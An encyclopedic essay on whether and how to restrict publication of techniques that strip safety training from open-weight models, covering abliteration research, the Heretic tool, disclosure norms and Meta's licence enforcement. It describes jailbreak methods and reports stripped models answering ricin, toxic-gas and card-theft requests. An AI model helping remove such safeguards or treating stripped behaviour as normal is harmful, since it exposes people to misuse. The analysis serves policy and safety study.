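# Governing the public release of techniques that strip safety behavior from open-weight models

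## Open-weight models and the removal of their safety training

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known chatbots run on closed models, which their developers keep on their own machines and customers use through a website or programming interface. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a bomb. The developer of a closed model keeps control of that training, but anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can undo it. A good deal of public material now helps people do so, including research papers that explain why the refusals are fragile, free software that automates the work, and thousands of altered models ready for download. Laws and professional norms have only begun to address whether anyone should restrict this material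 and, if so, who.

### Weights, safety training and recall

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that together determine what output it produces from a given input. A large model has many billions of them. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the NPR journalist Huo Jingnan compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training a leading model, which means finding good values for its weights, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Many people call models with published weights "open source". The term is loose because developers mostly keep back the training code and data, but the weights are enough for anyone who wants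 to alter a model.

In pretraining, a model processes trillions of word fragments of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) collects evidence that the model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Safety training comes later and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, with large numbers of workers instructing it when and how to decline. Some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that models refuse harmless ones.

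A company that runs a closed model can supplement the model's refusals by screening inputs and outputs with separate filters, watching accounts for signs of abuse, banning users and checking who its customers are. These controls all sit outside the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside it, which honest businesses may find useful, but anyone else can switch the filter off. Safety training is therefore the main protection that comes with the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes such training as often "easily reversible" for people who have the weights.

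A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer and needs no internet connection, so its developer cannot see what anyone asks it. The developer also cannot take it back. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for users who have downloaded gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

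A website that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face, can delete its own copy of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) similarly advises that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer one. Neither measure removes the copies people have already downloaded.

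People value open-weight models for the same properties that make them hard to govern. Users can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Researchers can study the internals, and groups that could never afford to train a model can adapt one to a minority language. No supplier can change or withdraw the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda by scientists from several countries, acknowledges that closing some models might do harm by hindering open science or concentrating power. A ban on open release would lose all these benefits. Restricting the techniques and products that strip safety training is a narrower measure, and whether it can work depends on what they do to a model and who publishes them.

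### Jailbreaks and lasting changes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Methods include rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and writing it as a poem. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open-weight models. They do not change the weights, so the next user who makes the same request plainly still gets a refusal. The company behind a closed model can study the jailbreak, train the model against it, and close the accounts of people who use it. Success rates for these attacks have been falling, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes them as relatively high.

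Refusal removal is any lasting change to a model's weights that stops it from refusing requests. Some people do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Others edit the weights directly, a method commonly called abliteration. Both methods produce a new set of files, a stripped model, which answers harmful requests from anyone who has a copy, without any trick in the prompt.

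In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential users by resources, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with means comparable to a developer's. They argue that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any one of them, because a skilled team can remove a model's safety training once and release the result to people who could never have done the work. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so a company that publishes weights accepts the point. Removing safety training has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to be a job for a senior data scientist and that a cheap laptop is now enough.

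Fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident, and Tse and colleagues point to research in which ordinary, benign training data had this effect. A ban on releasing any model with weaker refusals than its parent would therefore catch developers who did not intend to weaken them. Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning services that some companies sell. In those cases the altered model stays on the company's machines, and the company can shut it down. When someone removes refusals from an open-weight model, they also hold the weights, which makes the change hard to reverse.

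### Refusing and not knowing

Removing a model's safety training leaves its knowledge largely in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If safety training is mostly such a wrapper, removing it exposes what the model learned in pretraining. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it.

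Training a model to refuse and keeping dangerous knowledge out of it are separate protections. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still contain the explanation, and removing its refusals makes that explanation available. But nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, as Tse and colleagues point out. Developers can aim to prevent such learning by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering has limits, since a user can supply the missing information along with the question, and it suits some subjects better than others. Much knowledge about computer security is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and it is an open research problem whether a developer can keep a model from learning to attack networks while leaving it good at defending them.

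How much a stripped model matters depends heavily on what the original could do. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with ordinary public sources. The capabilities of open-weight models have been rising fast. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of two recent open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, one of which involved a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The stronger model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months that the institute had measured through most of 2025. These results cover only hacking, against networks without active defenders, and do not carry over to biology or explosives.

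In the same tests, the institute used the models largely as their developers had released them, and safeguards hardly got in its way. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. Removing refusals from a model that rarely refuses makes little difference. It makes the most difference when the original model contains a great deal of knowledge and its developer carefully trained it to withhold some of it.

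### What people release, and who can restrict it

"Publishing abliteration" can refer to a research finding, an automated tool, a model stripped of its safety training, or a paid service that runs such a model. Different people control each of these, and withdrawing each has a different effect.

| What someone releases | Who could restrict it | What withdrawal achieves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research finding | The author; a journal or conference; in rare cases a state | Very little, because readers keep the knowledge |
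| Automated tool | The author; the code host; a state | Fewer new users and perhaps no updates; existing copies still run |
| Stripped model | The uploader; the model host; the original developer, through its licence; a state | A barrier to casual users; existing copies persist |
| Paid service | The provider and its suppliers; a state | An end to access through that provider |

In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. This work became a scientific foundation for abliteration. An author can withhold such a result or leave out details, and a journal can ask for cuts, but AI researchers commonly post papers online before any journal has seen them, so the author's decision matters most. A retraction marks a paper as withdrawn, but people who have read it still know the finding. Computer security has a practice called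 coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. This practice is poorly suited to open-weight models because the maker can improve the next release, but updates to the current one reach only users who choose to install them.

A tool lets people apply the finding without understanding it. Heretic, the best-known example, is available on the code host GitHub. A code host can remove a program, but anyone who has already copied it can upload it elsewhere. Unlike an idea, though, a program may fail on newer models if its author stops maintaining it, so pressure on authors and code hosts could have some effect even when old copies survive.

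Anyone who can run a model can use a stripped one, and Tse and colleagues identify the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining points of control. The original developer has less control because, although its licence can forbid harmful uses, people who alter a model and upload it again do not reliably keep those terms. The host has to judge a model's purpose from a file and a description. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that removing a model's safeguards does not by itself show that someone designed it for such a purpose. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down one stripped model whose maker advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions.

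Paid services matter most for the largest models, which need more computing power than a private individual is likely to own. Inference providers run models on their own machines and sell access to them, so customers don't need that hardware. In September 2026, the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* that a start-up was selling access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. Z.AI had published the model's weights in August, after letting vetted security partners test it, and the stripped version was on sale within weeks. According to the report, the start-up's models still do not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The provider of a stripped model can therefore impose limits, monitor traffic and close accounts, as the operator of a closed model can. Someone who only uploads the stripped weights gives up these controls. A regulator that wants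 to stop a paid service can act against an identifiable business, but a rival can offer the same service wherever the stripped weights circulate.

States can in principle act on any of the four, but only within their own territory. Open-weight models are often modified several times in different jurisdictions, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. 商傳媒 reported that, as of September 2026, the US government's voluntary pre-release safety checks did not apply to open models and no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

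Action against one kind of release also leaves the others available. If a host deletes a stripped model, someone with the tool can make another, and if the tool disappears, a competent programmer can rebuild it from the research. Stopping the research before publication would have the widest effect but also do the most harm, because developers need the same knowledge to find out what their own models can do without refusals. Tse and colleagues want developers to attempt that kind of tampering before every open release.

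Medicine has a precedent in psychosurgery, which destroys brain tissue to treat mental disorder. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz published his first results openly in 1936, and surgeons in other countries soon took up the operation, whose best-known form is lobotomy. Ten years later the American physician Walter Freeman introduced a version that took minutes and did not require a surgeon. The technique became simpler and spread widely before doctors had tested it well, and critics of refusal removal worry about the same pattern. Medicine did eventually investigate psychosurgery, restrict it and largely give it up. The comparison is weakest on copying. Every lobotomy needed a practitioner and a patient, so a hospital or health ministry could always prevent the next one, but a model stripped of its refusals has to be made only once and can then be copied.

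## Publishing the research findings, 2023 to 2026

Researchers published the science behind refusal removal in academic papers that anyone could read. In 2023 several groups showed that a small amount of cheap fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI later summarised the result for policymakers (Stanford HAI, 2024). In 2024 Arditi and colleagues published a paper tracing refusal to a small part of a model's workings. Whether the researchers should have published, and in how much detail, depends on who could use the warning and what they could do with it.

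### What the authors have said

In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan (2024) interviewed the director of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of current AI systems. Ladish had co-written two of the 2023 papers. He said most people in the field probably expected safety training to be cheap to remove, but nobody had tested it. The team had started on an older model when Meta released Llama 2 and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly promised to prioritise safety. Ladish thought Llama 2's safety training was pretty decent, which made it a fairer test.

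Ladish mainly wanted the public to know that a developer's safeguards do not constrain someone who has the model's weights. This applies to stolen weights as well as published ones, so the finding also mattered to companies that keep their models closed.

The team deliberately left out details of its method because, Ladish told Filan in an interview, it had not wanted to make removing safety behavior very easy. By the time of the interview, about six months after publication, that worry had faded, because many other people had done the same thing or shown other ways to do it. Filan had seen at least three papers with basically the same result in October 2023 alone. Withholding the details therefore caused little delay, though readers could still understand the main point without them.

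Filan also raised a common complaint that such research often fails to check whether a model's harmful answers go beyond what a search engine would find. Ladish agreed that this was the right comparison, and said that the altered Llama 2 would answer any question but was "just not that smart". The low stakes made the 2023 decision easier, but published findings remain available after more capable models are released. According to Stokel-Walker's article for the news site Transformer, Anthropic found in September 2026 that the far more capable GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after researchers removed its safety restrictions.

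"I honestly feel a bit torn," Arditi told Transformer in November 2026, in an article about whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models. The researcher was ambivalent about what other people had built on the finding, which is well short of regretting its publication.

### Coordinated disclosure for software and closed models

In computer security, coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the maker of the flawed program. If the flaw affects several makers, the researcher can go to a coordinator. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the example of the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has taken reports and helped arrange fixes since 1988. The researcher then keeps the flaw secret during an embargo of a few weeks to a few months while the maker writes a patch. After the maker releases the patch,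 often as an automatic update, the researcher publishes the finding and takes the credit. The time limit gives the researcher leverage because the flaw will be published even if the maker does nothing.

Reporting a flaw privately and disclosing it only after it is fixed can work for a closed model, because the developer controls every copy. OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a repost of a Wired news report, describes a case from late 2023. Outside researchers found that an odd, repetitive request made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reveal pieces of personal information from its training data, including parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses. They worked with OpenAI to make sure it had fixed the flaw before they disclosed it publicly.

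In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, AI safety researchers who have reported jailbreaks themselves, could find only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from discussing even flaws it has already fixed without its consent, which is in effect an indefinite embargo. The agreements also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

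Other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has since introduced a better arrangement, at least for hacking. Anyone can report a jailbreak that unlocks the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

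Companies can usually fix a jailbreak in a closed model once they know about it, so the main thing missing is an adequate system for reporting jailbreaks. Developers of open-weight models can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Where the steps fail for open weights

The first difficulty is reporting the technique. A method for removing refusals may work on many developers' models, so a researcher has to find and warn all of them, and perhaps also the people who have built new versions of those models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The paper leaves for future work flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning.

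Patching released models also fails, because each user decides whether to install an update. People install browser security patches because they are the likely victims of the flaw, but someone who wants a model without refusals will keep the old copy. Released models are therefore as vulnerable when the embargo ends as they were on the day the technique was reported.

Publishing a way to strip safety behavior from open-weight models is more like publishing a flaw in door locks than a flaw in software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

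Warning developers about a method before they release a model still lets them try to harden its weights. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) reports on a defence from Carnegie Mellon University that works on a finished model. In the researchers' own tests, it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 88.7% to 18%, but people who hold the weights can attack them in other ways. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work more laborious. The Carnegie Mellon defence also appeared more than two years after Arditi's paper, a delay far longer than an ordinary software embargo.

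Authors can also publish a finding without the code, which delays people who can run a program but not write one. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that the delay may be short, because publication often triggers further work that makes the technique easier to use.

Another option, which biologists have also debated, is to share the details only with vetted researchers. The team behind Grover, a 2019 model designed to generate fake news so that others could study the threat, at first gave its larger weights only to researchers who requested them by email. It released them to everyone several months later. Small research groups can't easily check who is asking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would vet people who submit jailbreaks, grade the severity of each jailbreak and notify every affected developer at once. The same clearinghouse could also take reports about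 refusal removal.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to weigh whether to publish a finding. Publication helps attackers more if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. Those of middling skill gain most, because they can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Publication helps defenders if the finding is new to them and more of them start working on a solution, provided that an effective solution exists and can reach everyone who needs it. These criteria favor publishing software flaws, because attackers often find them independently, a patch may take only weeks, and updates deliver it to users.

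For AI research, the two authors tentatively took a gloomier view, that publication would on balance worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. The case for publishing refusal-removal techniques is also weak, but for a different reason, since no fix reaches the models people have already downloaded.

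Publishing the 2023 fine-tuning result probably told skilled attackers little, because most of the field expected it and several groups reached it at once. Few people outside AI research were likely to reach the 2024 insight of Arditi and colleagues, but attackers could by then remove safety behavior through fine-tuning, so the insight gave them another way to do what they already could.

Among defenders, a company like Meta employs many people who could have discovered the weakness themselves, but regulators and most businesses that download models do not. Regulators and these businesses had the most to learn from the warning, although they could do little with the technical details.

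How long a team should withhold a new method of refusal removal depends on how long developers need to prepare and how soon someone else would publish it. Suppose a team discovers a method in January and immediately warns a developer, which needs six months to harden its next model, due in July. If nobody else would find the method for 15 months, the team can wait to publish until the hardened model is released in July, which keeps the method from users of the older models for six months. If another group would find and publish it after two months, the developer can still release its hardened model in July because it was warned in January, but the team's silence keeps the method from users of the older models for only two months.

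Warning the developer is worthwhile in both cases. Withholding publication helps only until someone else rediscovers the technique or the developer hardens the model, whichever comes first. If the developer ignores the warning, the July model will be released with the weakness and cannot be recalled, which is a good reason to set a publication date at the start. Withholding publication is also less useful if the developer needs outside help to find a defence, because outsiders cannot work on a problem they do not know about.

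The three papers of October 2023 suggest that rediscovery can happen very quickly in practice. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that quick rediscovery makes withholding a method pointless. They want each researcher to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". In the invented case, if the group two months behind would follow the same rule, it would also withhold the method. The relevant delay is the time until someone willing to publish the method finds it, which might be nearer 15 months.

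### GPT-2 and the search for a norm

AI researchers had this argument in 2019 about releasing a model rather than a method. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the largest in November.

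Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 borrowed from computer security too, Shevlane and Dafoe found in their review of the dispute. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. Later, defending the immediate release of the Salesforce team's own model, Socher accepted that there were dangers but argued that they called for more openness, so that researchers could study and guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that an embargo on a software flaw often lasts about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several months.

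The comparison with software was weak. An embargo gives a software maker time to write a patch, but no patch could stop readers from believing fake text, so OpenAI's delay could only give people time to study the problem and prepare. The Brown students showed that a single laboratory's restraint does not last. Staged release also suits a model better than a research finding, because researchers can hold back the details of a finding but its main point comes out all at once. OpenAI could withhold a larger model while it watched how people used a smaller one, and Casper and colleagues still recommend that developers experiment with partial access before a full open release.

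After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, began to consider norms for publishing AI research. In its 2021 recommendations, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, it urged researchers to write about the possible harms of their work, laboratories to review those harms earlier in a project, and conferences to consider them in peer review. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had already begun requiring a statement of broader impacts in 2020, and its reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

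Conference rules make authors think about misuse, which has some value. They do little to control publication, because conferences act too late. Arditi and colleagues posted their paper online in June 2024, months before NeurIPS accepted it. A norm meant to affect timing has to apply before authors post, so it has to come from their employers, their funders or their own habits.

### Legal protection for researchers

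Authors will not warn developers before publishing if doing so gets them into trouble. Many AI companies' terms restrict outsiders from probing or reverse-engineering their models. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who follow stated rules while doing such work. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields, called for one. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, welcomed the paper as an extension of its own campaign for researchers who study online platforms.

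The paper also proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that a flaw in one system often turns up in others with similar training data or designs, so a report to one company is not enough. The proposed good-faith rules would require researchers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly. HackerOne, which runs software disclosure programmes and has a commercial interest in the outcome, supports the plan.

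By 2026, researchers could use FLARE-AI to send one flaw report to several developers, coordinators and databases. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes two years of preparation, including trials with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations while designing it. Only three of the 12 existing systems they surveyed allowed anonymous reports, and many AI researchers did not know the channels existed. Longpre's team considers legal protection still essential, and a reporting form cannot provide it.

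Safe harbor matters less in one respect for work on open-weight models, because a person who tests a downloaded model has no account to lose and the developer cannot see the tests. But the model's licence may still forbid the work, and some countries' criminal laws on tools could conceivably apply. If a test of an image model produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping it as evidence may be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

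A safe harbor could also give authors a reason of their own to warn developers before publishing a refusal-removal technique, though this was not the main aim of the 2025 proposals. The protection depends on following rules, so developers or legislators could add a rule for refusal removal, such as requiring notice to the affected developers some weeks before publication.

### Publishing in full or holding back

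Nobody can recall released weights, which is as much a reason to publish these techniques as to keep them secret. A developer that wrongly trusts its safety training may release a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and it cannot undo the release. Regulators and customers are no better able to judge the training if they have only the developer's word. A demonstration that other people can repeat gives them stronger evidence than a researcher's assurance. Publication also brings in people whom a private warning to developers would have missed, including the Carnegie Mellon team. Casper and colleagues expect openness about methods and evaluations to be key to any rigorous science of managing these models.

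Most of this supports publishing the result, but less of it supports publishing every detail. The 2023 team made its point while only sketching its method. Only people who build defences really need the details, and authors could send the details to them directly if they knew who they were. When a problem is still open, authors usually do not know who is working on defences, which is the best reason for full publication.

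Some people go further and say that defenders need models without refusals. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company used the model during a fully autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models hindered its defence. The episode is good evidence that refusals can hamper legitimate work, but weaker evidence for publishing ways to remove them, since a developer could instead give vetted security staff a less restricted model.

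People who favour withholding these methods can reply that authors cannot recall a paper either. A method tested on the weak models of 2023 or 2024 was still available when much stronger ones arrived, and by then less skilled people could use it. The defence came years later and protects only new releases. On this view, authors should at least delay publication until developers have had a chance to respond.

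The usual objection to restraint in publishing is that it works only if nearly everyone shows it. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should choose the rule they want for the whole field. That is a good answer for a funder or a large laboratory, which can impose a rule on many people, but it is much less persuasive to a small team that knows its rivals will publish next month.

On this evidence, the 2023 authors were right to publish, and leaving out some details did no harm. The 2024 paper is harder to judge. It contained a new insight, and giving developers a few months' notice would have done little harm to science, but the notice might not have achieved much when a strong defence was still two years away. Both findings are now permanently public, so any norm can apply only to new work, such as a method that defeats the Carnegie Mellon defence. Early warning of such a method would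 be more useful, because developers could still decide not to rely on that defence in weights they had not yet released.

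## The Heretic tool and Meta's legal notice

The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues gave skilled programmers a new way to remove a model's refusals, but they still had to understand the method and adapt it to each model. In 2025 the German software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that does this work automatically. An alert from the law firm Akerman describes automation as Heretic's contribution, since the underlying research was already public.

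Before Heretic existed, people could already download a model without refusals if an expert had altered a suitable one and uploaded it. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the time of the NPR report that WYSU carried in 2026. Heretic let people strip a model of their choice themselves, including an obscure or very recent one, without waiting for an expert.

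Removing safeguards also became fast and cheap. Weidmann said he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice said a laptop costing about $400 was enough. That is plausible for small models, but the largest open-weight models need far more memory than such a laptop has. Developers, by comparison, have spent millions of dollars on their models' safeguards.

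### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice published tests of altered models, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of the poison ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

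The test is good evidence that someone outside the field can use the tool, but weaker evidence of danger. Toxicology references give lethal doses, and the article does not compare the models' answers with what a search engine would have found. Llama 3.3 was also about a year and a half old by then and well behind the best open-weight models. The abuse stories are stronger evidence of danger because the text itself is the harm, whether or not it is accurate.

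Alice had not told Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper. That would be a serious lapse in ordinary software security, but a warning would have achieved little here because Heretic had been public for months and Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Google also said it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that it assesses what its models can do and does not release those that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient mitigation. Neither answer depended on the models' refusals surviving after the weights were released.

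GitHub explained that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but permits source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security work. GitHub wrote that rule for hacking tools, and Heretic fits it awkwardly because the program doesn't attack anyone's computer and alters only files the user already has.

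Weidmann told the newspaper that, by his count, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The first figure is plausible given the 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face. The second, about 3,700 downloads per model, is harder to interpret. It certainly does not represent 13 million people, because one person may download many models, or the same one several times, and automated systems download models too. The total is roughly the number of downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone gets in four months, and it suggests a large audience for a product of this kind.

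### Weidmann's case for unrestricted models

Weidmann, who died in late November 2026, defended the tool publicly under his own name. He told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that people can use it in many ways. In his view, criminals' use of models is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

He also objected that a "very small set of entities", by which he meant the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable. He said this created a stifling intellectual climate in which he did not want to work. In his last post on GitHub, which the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal described in December 2026, he wrote that AI could gradually become the lens through which people see the world, so people ought to shape that lens independently.

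Third, he argued to NPR that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, the result "will lock in power structures forever". The inequality he described is real, because a developer can always run its own model without the refusals it trains into the public version.

The comparison with a search engine works for facts already in print. It works less well when a model writes a program to order or finds the mistake in a user's failed attempt, which a search engine does not do. Weidmann's argument about the companies was stronger. Developers' refusals reflect commercial caution and sometimes political pressure, as well as danger. Chinese models, for instance, tend to deflect questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and few people outside China would call it misuse to remove that behavior. But someone who removes all of a model's refusals to ask about the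 history of Tiananmen Square also gets a model that will help with fraud.

The argument from power supports open weights better than it supports removing refusals. An unaltered open-weight model already gives a small business or a dissident most of what the model can do. Removing the refusals adds the rest, and some people who want the rest will use it against others no more powerful than themselves. For example, Alice found a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic.

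Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, raised the main objection. He told the Financial Times that removing safety features used to take a better informed and more persistent person, but now the average person can do it much more easily. The need for skill had been an unintended safeguard because it kept out impulsive or lazy people, just as the need for a surgeon had limited lobotomy before a simpler version of the operation arrived.

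Weidmann would hardly have disputed this, since he wanted ordinary people to have these models. He could have replied that the average person did not need Heretic, because downloading a finished stripped model takes even less skill than making one. That reply is strong as long as hosts leave stripped models up. If they began deleting them, the tool would matter much more, because unskilled people could use it to replace the deleted models.

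### What Meta demanded and what the project removed

Meta took legal action in May 2026. AI Signal (2026), a digest of Reddit discussions, mentioned it on 26 May, the day after the Financial Times article appeared. A service provider acting for Meta sent the notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises the project's own statement on Reddit. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that the notice came by email and concerned derivatives of Llama, which are altered versions of Meta's models. It is unclear whether Meta alleged copyright infringement, a breach of its licence or both.

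The project complied at once, removing every Llama derivative from the model collections it controlled. It announced that it was "recanting" them, a joke on its name. Weidmann, who signed the statement as "Chief Heretic", also mentioned the lawsuits and investigations over how Meta had made Llama. He ended by wishing for AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reports this wish as the project's mission, but coming from Weidmann it must have been sarcastic.

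The removal covered only a small part of what was in circulation. The program remained available on GitHub, according to the Financial Times. Meta's demand did not cover models the project had made from other companies' weights, or Llama derivatives that other people had made with Heretic and uploaded under their own accounts. Meta would have had to pursue those derivatives one by one or ask the hosts to remove them.

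Meta had tried the second route once before. In March 2023 it sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program for downloading the first LLaMA model and other users' copies of that program. Meta (2023) asked GitHub to cut off access and act against the account holder. Under American copyright law, a host that promptly removes material after such a notice is generally protected from liability for it. If the uploader objects, the host must restore the material within about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. Most hosts therefore remove the material when they receive a notice, and many uploaders never object.

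Meta's legal position was simpler in 2023 than in 2026. It had offered the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved, so anyone else who copied the weights had no permission at all. Meta released its later models under licenses that let anyone copy and modify them on certain conditions. To object to a particular modification, it has to show that the person broke those conditions.

### A licence as a means of control

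Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) allows people to use, copy, distribute and modify the model, and expressly covers the trained weights. Anyone who shares an altered version must include the licence and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it.

The licence also incorporates a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which anyone who uses the model accepts, bans uses such as terrorism and child exploitation. It also forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures or helping others do so. A person who uploads a stripped Llama 4 has therefore broken the terms even if nobody misuses it, so Meta does not have to prove harm. Meta can also object if the stripped model's name does not begin with "Llama", as the licence requires.

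The ban on helping others could conceivably apply to a tool's author, but only if the author had accepted Meta's terms by using Llama. The ban gives Meta no claim over the code of a program like Heretic, which Meta did not write.

Two legal doubts weaken the licence further. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer calculates them and copyright normally requires a human author. If it does not, Meta can claim only for breach of contract, and only against people who agreed to the contract. Someone who downloads a stripped copy from a third party can plausibly say they never agreed. An individual developer who receives a letter from one of the world's largest companies is unlikely to test either point in court, so the notice may have been effective whatever its legal merits.

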